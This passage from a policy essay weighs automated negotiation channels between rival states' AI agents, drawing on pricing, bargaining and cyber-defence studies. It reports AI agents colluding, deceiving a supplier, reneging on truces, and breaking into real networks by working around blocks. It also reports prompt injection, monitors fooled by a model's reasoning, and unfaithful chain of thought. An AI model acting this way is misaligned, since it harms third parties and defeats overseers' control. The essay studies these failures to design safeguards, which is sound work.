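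*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that learned restraint would carry over. Agents instructed to value future profits kept prices high, while those instructed to care mainly about the present set competitive prices. If incidents are rare, A and B would likewise have less reason for restraint, because it brings little benefit today if their next encounter is two years away. Collusion also weakened as competitors were added, with the reported price increase falling from 36 per cent with three patient agents to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

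A language model and a Q-learning program did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods, apparently because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to establish a pattern. Fish and colleagues, however, found that prices stayed high when firms used different kinds of pricing agents, so the result probably depends on which agents meet. Neither experiment closely matches a case in which A uses a language model and B uses a table of rules, but the first gives A little reason to count on B's system recognizing a conciliatory move.

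### What a channel adds

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had volunteers play competing firms, with and without a chat. Talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, but the gain was largest in medium-sized groups. Very small groups can often coordinate without talking, so talking helps them less. Groups also continued to collude successfully after the researchers switched the chat off. If machines behaved similarly, A and B might gain less from a channel than a larger group of states would, but some of its effect could persist after it closed.

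*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) similarly compared language-model sellers that could message each other with sellers that could not. Those that could tried to coordinate significantly more often, and their asking prices stayed high and grew more alike. Without messages, asking prices did not stay above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Sellers in this market therefore mostly needed messages to coordinate, unlike those in Fish and colleagues' market.

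The sellers who could talk nevertheless earned less in total over the 30 rounds. High asking prices may have lost them sales at first, since they turned more of the higher prices into profit towards the end. For most of the auction, though, their agreement seems to have benefited neither the buyers nor the sellers' own principals.

Agents have also formed cartels in vending simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models manage machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

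Models differ greatly in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 always declined. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so this comparison is only suggestive.

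Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows a clearer contrast. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and refused every time. A government that updated its agent might likewise find that the new version treats a rival's offers quite differently. A model that has learned to refuse cartels might even refuse a sensible truce, although nobody seems to have tested this.

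The cartels were also unreliable. Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) describes a game in which every model paid $1.50 for a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the lower price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but the management never intervened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke cooperative agreements with rival agents.

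All of these games included email, so we cannot tell from them how much email contributed. They do show that agents can use it to arrange a truce and then exploit whoever keeps to it. In a market, the broken truce saved customers a cent, but at the disputed line it would leave A's patrol holding back while B's interceptors advanced.

### Where competition law draws the line

American competition law focuses mainly on agreements. It has long relied on a ban on secret deals between competitors to keep prices fair, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains. If two firms watch each other's prices and independently keep their own high, a prosecutor may have no agreement to point to. Programs can also keep prices high without a deal by punishing and then forgiving a rival's price cuts.

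Software shared by several competitors can connect them even if they never speak. Sharing a supplier is not illegal in itself. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels in Las Vegas had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. But the US Justice Department had sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Since January 2026, California has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

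These rules do not settle what happens when a firm's agent colludes without being told to. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm could face an investigation because its agent, told to maximise profit, did so by colluding. The collusion might raise the firm's short-term earnings, but it would also expose the firm to a risk it never chose to take.

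The shared-data cases are also relevant to the proposal to let an outside body inspect rivals' agents or mediate between them, because that body would hold both sides' secrets, much as a shared pricing service does. An inspector certifying one narrow fact would need fewer of those secrets than a mediator.

### Who pays for the truce?

Competition authorities try to prevent the kind of restraint that A and B need. Two firms that stop undercutting each other may use similar signals, promises and punishments to two patrols that stop jamming each other, but the firms' restraint harms their buyers. In Calvano and colleagues' market, raising the price from the competitive level to the monopoly level earns the two firms about $23 more between them per period and, by the standard economic measure, costs buyers about $39. At the line, a few minutes of mutual restraint would benefit both governments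 and probably nearly everyone nearby.

But a bargain that ends a clash between A and B could harm a third party. The agents might move both patrols twenty kilometres south, into waters claimed by State C. Each government would avoid a fight without conceding to the other, so neither would have much reason to object, but C would have ten foreign drones off its coast. The two sides might also reach such an arrangement without talking. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), competing agents that could sell several products divided the markets among themselves without being told to. Two patrol systems could similarly end up keeping to separate parts of the sea, including parts that C's fishing boats use.

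Banning a direct channel would not rule out a silent arrangement of this kind. A channel would leave messages for officials to examine, but detecting a harmful understanding in time would depend on oversight. A pre-authorised menu protects against explicit deals better than open negotiation does, because its drafters can exclude any term that moves forces towards a third country. In open negotiation, the agent itself would have to recognise the harm, with C absent from the conversation.

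In the pricing experiments, the agents mostly pursued the profit they had been told to pursue, and none was shown to deliberately betray its principal. The experiments illustrate how an agent can harm outsiders by giving its principal what it asked for, a danger that would exist even if agents were perfectly loyal.

### Warmth, dominance and manipulation

An agent can also serve its principal poorly by making a bad bargain. The largest test of bargaining styles is a competition run by researchers at MIT and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). They asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent faced every other. One scenario was a simple haggle over a chair. The others, a tenancy and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

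The 2025 analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000.

Agents instructed to be friendly and sympathetic reached deals significantly more often than colder agents. In the scenarios with several issues, they earned more overall as a result, but less per completed deal. Dominant agents earned more per completed deal, but the two sides had less value to share. Participants chose their own instructions, so the friendly agents may have differed from the cold ones in other ways too.

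Which style would serve A better depends on how much A loses if the agents fail to agree. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 per cent of incidents and concedes 10 each time, while a dominant agent reaches a deal in 80 per cent and concedes 5. If A loses 100 in a deadlock, its average loss is 19 with the warm agent and 24 with the dominant one. If A loses only 20 in a deadlock, the averages are 11 and 8. The averages are equal when the deadlock loss is 50, so an agent suited to a dangerous incident could concede too much in a minor dispute. B could also exploit a consistently warm agent by staging minor disputes. The competition did not test this, because it examined single encounters.

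The most successful agent overall followed instructions to reason through its goals, limits and possible concessions before making an offer, not just to adopt a tone. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals and the 93rd for its own share. An agent at the disputed line might not have time for this preparation, although A's officials could do some of it in peacetime.

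Another agent claimed the largest share by using prompt injection, which means putting commands into a message so that the model reading it treats them as instructions. Its opponents revealed what they were prepared to offer, and it then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. They rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking. A military rival might not care about its rating if it could learn how far A's patrol was willing to retreat.

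The winning agent included safeguards against this kind of attack, and newer models may resist it better than GPT-4o-mini did. Restricting the channel to numbered signals or menu items would remove the free text that carries the commands. B could still learn about A's limits by making offers and watching the replies, but it could not tell A's agent to disclose them.

A bargaining agent can also lie without attacking the other model. In one of Andon Labs' solo games, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. That supplier matched the invented price, which benefited the business at the supplier's expense. The same model refused about thirty chances to collude, so good behaviour towards competitors did not guarantee honesty in a negotiation.

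### A disadvantage that people did not notice

The MIT competition held the model constant and varied the instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model as well. In December 2025, the company interviewed 69 of its employees about things they wanted to buy or sell, then gave each an agent with a $100 budget. The agents haggled without human intervention. In the market whose deals were real, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

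Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals were not carried out. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the Claude Opus 4.5 agents used elsewhere. This let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

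The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

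Colleagues trading used goods have little reason to exploit one another, and an unfavourable deal in the parallel markets cost nobody any money. A navy would also examine a settlement more carefully than someone selling a bicycle would examine a deal. Still, if B's agent were stronger than A's, the settlement an official in A saw at minute ten might look perfectly reasonable. With a better agent, A might have ended the same clash by withdrawing the patrol five kilometres instead of ten, but the official could not tell that from the settlement.

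A short menu limits this kind of loss, because even the weakest agent cannot concede more than its principal has approved, but the agent may still choose badly from it. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage only because it had run the same market with different agents. A's government could similarly replay an incident with several agents in place of its own, but it would need a realistic copy of B's agent to know whether any of them would have done better.

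## Automated cyber defence: is there anyone to talk to?

In cyber defence, software already responds to hostile moves without waiting for a person, so the field offers a practical test of whether a direct channel would have anyone at the other end. Unlike the parties to a purchasing negotiation, a network defender often does not know whose agent is on the other side, and most wants to find out.

### What defenders do without asking

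Automated defence involves four main jobs. Detection compares network activity with known attacks or with the network's normal behaviour. Isolation disconnects a suspect machine from the others. Blocking refuses traffic from an address or disables an account, and patching repairs the flaw that let the intruder in.

Isolation and blocking are quick and fairly easy to reverse, so owners often let software do both on its own. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Defender products can automatically cut off a device or disable a user's account during an attack, and staff can undo this afterwards. A bad patch can break the program, so people tend to keep more control over patching. When Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, in October 2025, its researchers were still reviewing every patch before submitting it.

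DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has held two contests for systems that work without human help. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines defended their own copies of a set of programs while attacking their rivals' copies. They lost points if a repair slowed a program down or broke it. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, rewarded only finding, proving and repairing flaws. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, describes the entrants as fully autonomous systems that used large language models on real software projects. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction.

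The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. DARPA reports that they found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, which fits the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. CyberScoop reports 77 per cent, which fits a total of 70. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C.

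DARPA staff later recalled that a patch took 45 minutes on average. That is very fast for a repair, but 1,350 exchanges could take place in that time at two seconds each. A defender therefore has to rely on isolation and blocking during a fast incident.

All four jobs take place inside the defender's own network, which makes a loop much less likely. If B's software blocks A's access to a server in B, A loses a connection, but B has not touched anything of A's, so A's defensive system has nothing to respond to. The defender can still hurt itself, for instance by blocking a supplier whose address an attacker has forged, but it can reverse that mistake without anyone else's consent.

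### Striking back at the wrong machine

Striking back means breaking into or disabling the computers an attack seems to come from. American law generally forbids private companies from doing this. Governments have more freedom to do it, and they keep most of these operations secret.

In 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency, told *Wired* about a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would automatically detect and block attacks from abroad, and could fire back without human involvement. The American government has not publicly confirmed his account, but his objection to the idea holds whether or not the programme existed. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. Snowden warned that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the response could then hit a Russian hospital.

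With automated systems on both sides, the mistake could grow:

1. An intruder in State C takes over a hospital's server in A.
2. The intruder uses that server to attack a power company in B.
3. B's system traces the attack to the hospital's address and disables the server.
4. A's system did not notice the intruder, so it sees only an unprovoked attack on a hospital. It strikes B's system in return.

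From then on, A and B give each other reasons to continue, even if C, the intruder, logs off. C has provoked the exchange without making any public statement.

Attackers can fake features of their software as well as their addresses, and a defender with two seconds to respond has no time to investigate. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled earlier North Korean work. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then showed that somebody had faked one of the matching features. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in October 2020, more than two years later.

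A channel could help in the hospital case by letting B contact A rather than the attacker. Before striking, B's system could ask A's to isolate the server. A would have good reason to agree, since the intruder is abusing its hospital too. A might falsely claim that an intruder had hijacked the server, but B would not need to verify this, because it could see within seconds whether the attack had stopped.

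However, B could break the same loop at step 3 on its own by adopting a rule against automatic counterattacks. The request to A could then still end the attack sooner, but much less would depend on the reply.

### Criminals and spies have reasons not to answer

Most criminals will not identify themselves on any channel. Anthropic (2026) uses its own labels, such as "Generative Threat Group", for people who abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a label can help an investigator connect several attacks to the same people, but a defender can't use it to contact them.

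Ransomware gangs, criminals who lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment, often negotiate through anonymous chat pages that they run. These talks usually begin after the damage is done and can last for days. If a company's defensive software could make concessions to unidentified senders, a gang could extort the company faster. A channel for bargaining with criminals would therefore add risk and very little benefit.

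State intruders have a different reason to stay silent. Suppose B finds A's software in its power company's network. A may have put it there to spy, or to cut off the electricity in a war. If A only meant to spy, it might like to reassure B, but it would have to admit to the break-in, and a saboteur would send the same message. Even a link between governments does not remove this difficulty. In October 2016 Washington used one to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, and Moscow denied interfering.

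B may not want to talk either. If it tells A that it has found the software, A learns how good B's detection is and can hide the next intrusion better. Defenders sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for weeks.

A channel here would probably be useful for one-way warnings at most, such as "leave the power network". A could comply without replying or admitting anything, and B could check whether the software had gone. But the decision to send a warning involves intelligence and diplomacy, and it can usually wait for a person.

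### A search for spending on skin medicines

An agent that has strayed is more promising, because its owner is identifiable and did not want the incident. OpenAI's breach of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026 is the best-documented example. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products and was supposed to use published statistics.

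When the agent had difficulty finding them, it found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is run by the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. A journalist asked him whether a state was behind the intrusion, a natural question for anyone seeing it from outside.

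Australia's parliament later received almost 100 pages of messages about the case. The timeline below is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Times are Australian, and days are counted from the breach.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
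| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

A better channel could have saved much of the 38 days after 12 August. It could have done little about the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach, because neither the company nor Services Australia knew about it. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), considered the slow detection on both sides the main lesson.

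OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", so it looked like an ordinary report of a flaw. OpenAI also wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An owner's first message can therefore be wrong even when the owner volunteers it, which is a reason not to let a defender relax its defences automatically on receiving one.

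The Philadelphia incident was smaller. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the submission was marked as spam and never reached the police. The department learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic got in touch on 7 October.

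Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of misbehaviour, all of which the company judged to have had minimal impact. The false tip is harder for an automated defender to recognise than the Australian breach, because the agent that sent it broke into nothing and used the form as a member of the public would. A label identifying the sender as an Anthropic test agent would have been more useful than any negotiation.

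Both companies eventually came forward, and neither was dealing with a hostile government. If an agent strayed into a rival state's network, the company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing, or its own government might forbid it to call. The two cases show that agents stray and that their owners can take months to notice. But no automated system struck back in either case, so they can't show whether a channel would have stopped a clash.

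### Tell the agent to stop, or tell its owner?

A defender that notices a stray agent could send it a message asking it to leave. But the agent in the Australian case treated refusals as obstacles, which is some reason to doubt that this would work.

Better evidence comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic later restarted three of the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence they saw and observed what they did.

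- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.
- Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems had installed it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
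- An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real. In most of the replays, however, it carried on.

A stop signal addressed to the agent would therefore work on some models and fail on others, and the defender would not know which kind it was facing. An agent that obeyed every stop signal would also be easy for an attacker to switch off. The defender should instead send the signal to the system that runs the agent, because that system can end the task whatever the agent concludes.

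Owners already have some of the tools needed to stop an agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Owners still lack a way for an outsider to trigger such a stop.

That trigger may not need to be very fast. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a victim had noticed early and known whom to call, a person could have stopped the run well before it finished. Automatic stop requests matter more when the victim's system is about to strike back or the agent can do serious damage within minutes.

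### Signatures, contacts and stop requests

A defender first needs to know whose agent it has met, which a digital signature can show. The agent's owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The owner's system uses the secret key to attach a code to each message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code matches the message. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way since 2025 so that websites can recognise them. A signature proves which key produced a message, but not that the message is true.

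The agent should not control the key. In its incident, Mythos 5 found a disposable email service and opened an account under a new identity, and a stray agent that did this would not choose to sign its traffic. It is safer to keep the key in a gateway, a separate machine that all of the owner's traffic must pass through. But the agents in Anthropic's incidents got online through a route that was supposed to be closed, and traffic on such a route might bypass the gateway too. Stray agents may be especially likely to arrive unsigned, so B could not treat a missing signature as proof of an attack.

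The signature should also name whoever can stop the agent, which may not be the company that made the model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. A victim who contacted only Anthropic might have lost time while the company worked out who was in charge of the run.

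Somebody must also be reachable at the named address. Services Australia checked its tip-off inbox daily and took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email. Australia now plans to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. A reporting duty would help with delays like the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, if the report went to staff who could act on it.

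The United Nations launched its Global Points of Contact Directory in May 2024. States that choose to take part nominate diplomatic and technical officials whom others can contact about a cyber incident, and periodic test messages check that these officials respond. The directory gives rivals as well as friends someone to call. But it connects people, so it is slow in the same way as leaders' hotlines, and it lists officials rather than the companies that run most agents. If a Chinese ministry had found OpenAI's agent in its network, it could have used the directory to reach an American official, who would then have had to find the right person at OpenAI.

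A channel for strays would add a stop request that the owner's system must honour without waiting for approval. This request would need strict limits. If B could halt any of A's agents by reporting that they had strayed, B could send a hundred false reports just before an attack and shut down A's defences. The obligation should therefore cover only an agent's activity in the requester's network. B could tell A's system to keep agent 4071 out of B's servers for thirty minutes, but could not ask for anything that affected A's servers.

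With that limit, a false request does A very little harm, because a research agent loses only half an hour of access to one network. A genuine request could stop real damage. Neither system has to judge the other's motives or bargain over terms. If A had sent the agent on purpose, it would probably ignore the request, but B would be no worse off as long as it had kept its own blocks in place while it waited. B's officials could also treat A's silence as some evidence that A had sent the agent on purpose, although a broken gateway could produce the same silence.

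### The channel as a way in

Any system that reads messages from a rival gives the rival a way to influence it. A badly formed message can trigger a flaw in ordinary software. Wording alone may be enough to influence a language model, as it was in the MIT bargaining competition when one agent slipped commands into its offers.

A model can be misled even without a planned attack on it. When Anthropic tested one set of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. At the power company in B, a defender that accepted free-text explanations might let the intruder stay after reading a convincing account of routine maintenance.

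A fixed message format gives a rival fewer ways to attack the defending agent through its messages. Suppose each message can contain only an agent's number, a time, a signature and one of 32 numbered signals. A small conventional program can reject anything that does not fit, so a language model never has to read text written by the rival. Engineers can also test the defending agent's response to all 32 signals before connecting it, which would be impossible for every message a rival could write in free text.

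Some attacks would still be possible. A rival could record a valid message and send it again later, so each message needs a time stamp and a number that works only once. Owners can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing keys often and cancelling lost ones. A rival could flood the channel with requests, so the receiving system would need to cap how many it handles. That system should also keep its usual defences running if the channel fails, because otherwise an attacker could turn them off by cutting the link.

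## What human oversight a channel would need

Even if a rival cannot slip commands into a channel, it can still use the channel to win concessions that officials would have refused. No official can follow 300 exchanges in ten minutes, so people have to exercise most of their control before an incident, by limiting what the agent may do, and afterwards, by deciding whether its agreements stand.

### A sample mandate

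A mandate is the set of written limits within which an agent may speak and concede for its principal. A's government might give its patrol agent this one:

1. The agent may discuss the condition and movements of the six drones, their jamming, and B's radars and interceptors near the line. It may not discuss where the line runs, any other forces, or waters that a third state claims.
2. It may offer to stop jamming for a minute at a time, to hold the five working drones in place, or to withdraw them by up to five kilometres.
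3. It may not threaten anything harsher than A's standing rules would have produced without a channel.
4. Once it has reported a fault, no other drone may approach the line and the coastal battery stays on standby, unless B fires at something other than the stray or an officer orders otherwise.
5. Every agreement ends twenty minutes after the first message unless an official on each side renews it. The drones then return to their usual patrol with their jammers off.
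6. If no valid message arrives for six seconds, the agent stops making offers. The drones hold their positions, switch off their jammers and keep broadcasting where they are.

A can reverse all three concessions quickly. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drones could fly back from the longest withdrawal in less than two minutes. Requiring concessions to be reversible rules out one of the best signals of good faith, an invitation to shoot down the stray, because no official could bring the drone back at minute ten. The limit on force has part of the same effect as that invitation, since it keeps A's battery from responding if B does shoot.

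If the link breaks, switching off the jammers is the calmer choice, but B could then cut the link to get a concession it would otherwise have to bargain for. A's government might accept that risk because nobody is aboard the drones, but it would probably want a different default for a crewed ship.

B needs to know which promises A's agent has the power to make. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state generally cannot escape a treaty because its envoy ignored a restriction, unless it had told the other side about the restriction beforehand. Although a pause in jamming is not a treaty, A could likewise publish the permitted subjects, the ban on threats and the expiry time. It should keep the five-kilometre limit secret, because B would have little reason to settle for four if it knew that A's agent could give five.

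Limits that are safe for one incident may not be safe over fifty. In a letter about American rules on autonomous weapons, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. B could do the same to make A withdraw repeatedly. A could guard against this by allowing its agent, say, two withdrawals a month and requiring officials to approve any more.

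Something other than the agent should enforce the limits in its mandate. A simple conventional program could check each message before it reaches the radio and block any that breaks a limit. The program could easily check distances and times, but threats in free text are much harder to recognise, which is another reason to have the agent choose from numbered offers that officials have already read.

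### The incident with a mandate in force

Suppose that B has given its agent a matching mandate, and that both sides' other rules are the same as before.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Second 0 | The stray crosses the line. |
| Second 2 | B's radar locks on, and two of A's drones start jamming it. A's agent reports the fault and the stray's position. |
| Second 4 | B's system launches two interceptors under its old rule. Its agent acknowledges the report and offers to return the radar to search if the jamming stops. |
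| Second 6 | A's agent accepts for one minute. A's battery is still on standby. |
| Second 10 | B's agent asks A to withdraw its working drones by twelve kilometres. A's agent offers five if the interceptors stay twenty kilometres from the line, and B's agent accepts. |
| Second 16 | B's agent proposes that A's patrol keep its distance for two weeks. A's agent refuses, because no agreement may outlast twenty minutes. |
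| Second 40 | A's watch officer reads a summary of the terms in force. |
| Minute 10 | A's official can renew the terms, change them with B's consent, or cancel them. |
| Minute 20 | Anything that the officials have not renewed ends. |

The outcome is much better than in the first version of the incident, but only partly because of bargaining. The limit on force kept the battery on standby without any agreement with B. Bargaining stopped the jamming and kept the interceptors away from the line.

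Short agreements have to be renewed often, and any renewal can fail. The agents have to renew the one-minute pause in jamming nine times before the official is ready. If each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing, there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least one fails. Longer pauses would need fewer renewals, making a failure less likely, but a bad agreement would also last longer.

### What a supervisor can follow

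Two agents that each send a twenty-word message every two seconds produce 12,000 words in ten minutes. At 240 words a minute, a person would need fifty minutes to read them. The watch officer therefore needs a display showing the terms in force, what A's sensors detect B doing, and the time left, and can read the full log later.

Even a clear display does not ensure good supervision. In 2003, ten days after the crew that trusted its Patriot, an American missile-defence system, had shot down the British aircraft, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the army had responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby. When an incoming missile seemed to appear on the screens, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The software was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were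 ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 review that Patriot operators had learned in training to trust the software. Crews needed the automation because they could not have handled a heavy missile attack by hand. But the second accident suggests that a manual safeguard depends on how well operators understand what the machine will do next. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires displays that distinguish the actions operators must take from those the system will take. At the disputed line, a button marked "resume patrol" would be dangerous if it also restarted the jamming.

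Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97 per cent.

Training may reduce overreliance on AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Neither group of volunteers resembles a naval watch, though. A trained officer should do better than a student, but might not when tired and after hundreds of uneventful nights.

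An officer who has read only a summary should probably have just one quick control, which stops the bargaining and puts A's forces into the same safe default they would enter if the link broke. A's system should then notify B's system that a person has taken over. Otherwise the two sides could be following conflicting instructions, as the crews at Überlingen were.

### Why the log should record conduct

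Investigators will want to know why an agent made an offer, but the reasoning that a language-model agent writes out is an unreliable record of why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

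Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models then have much more difficulty keeping their purpose out of the text. OpenAI researchers reported later that year that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. An agent with two seconds to reply can write very little, so its reasoning would probably be among the least useful for oversight.

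The evidence from 2026 is also discouraging. In a study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a simple program failed to identify from deceptive agents' private reasoning which promises they would break. Anthropic's monitors missed an incident because they accepted the model's account of its surroundings. Agents may also hide meaning in their messages or weaken the programs that monitor them.

The program that guards the radio should therefore write the log. It can record each message, the time, the limit it checked the message against, and what the sensors then showed each side doing. Investigators could keep the agent's reasoning in a separate file and use it for leads.

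A separate monitor, preferably from a different supplier, could compare the log with events. It would stop the agent if A's drones moved in a way that no recorded agreement or rule explained, or if B's radar returned to fire control during a promised pause. False alarms must be rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged one message in a thousand and checked 300 messages per incident, it would needlessly stop the agent in about a quarter of incidents. This is a reason to rely on simple measurements rather than a second language model's judgement of the first.

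### Ratifying, reviewing and taking the blame

Under the sample mandate, an agreement ends if officials do nothing. If it continued by default, a temporary withdrawal could become permanent because nobody had examined it. Automation bias makes this more likely, as does the difficulty of noticing a poor bargain. Anthropic's employees had that difficulty when weaker agents traded for them.

Ending an agreement must be safe, or officials will feel forced to renew it. The sample mandate therefore sends the drones back to their usual patrol with their jammers off when an agreement ends. If A's official wants to renew and B's does not, the agreement should end for both after a minute's notice, so that neither system mistakes the change for an attack. Any agreement that goes beyond a brief pause should have no force until people confirm it. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, an unauthorised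 envoy's act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

A joint review should follow within weeks. American and Soviet naval officers met every year under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea to review encounters between their ships. Reviewers at the disputed line would have to establish whether the stray really failed, whether each side kept its promises, and whether the mandates need to change. They should also review incidents that ended well, because a bad rule can still lead to a good outcome by luck.

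A could use the log to assign responsibility internally. If the agent stayed within its mandate, the officials who approved the mandate would answer for the result. If it went beyond the mandate, those who built, tested and fielded the blocking program would have to explain why that program failed. An official who renews an agreement would be responsible for it from then on, but it would be unfair to blame them for something the summary left out.

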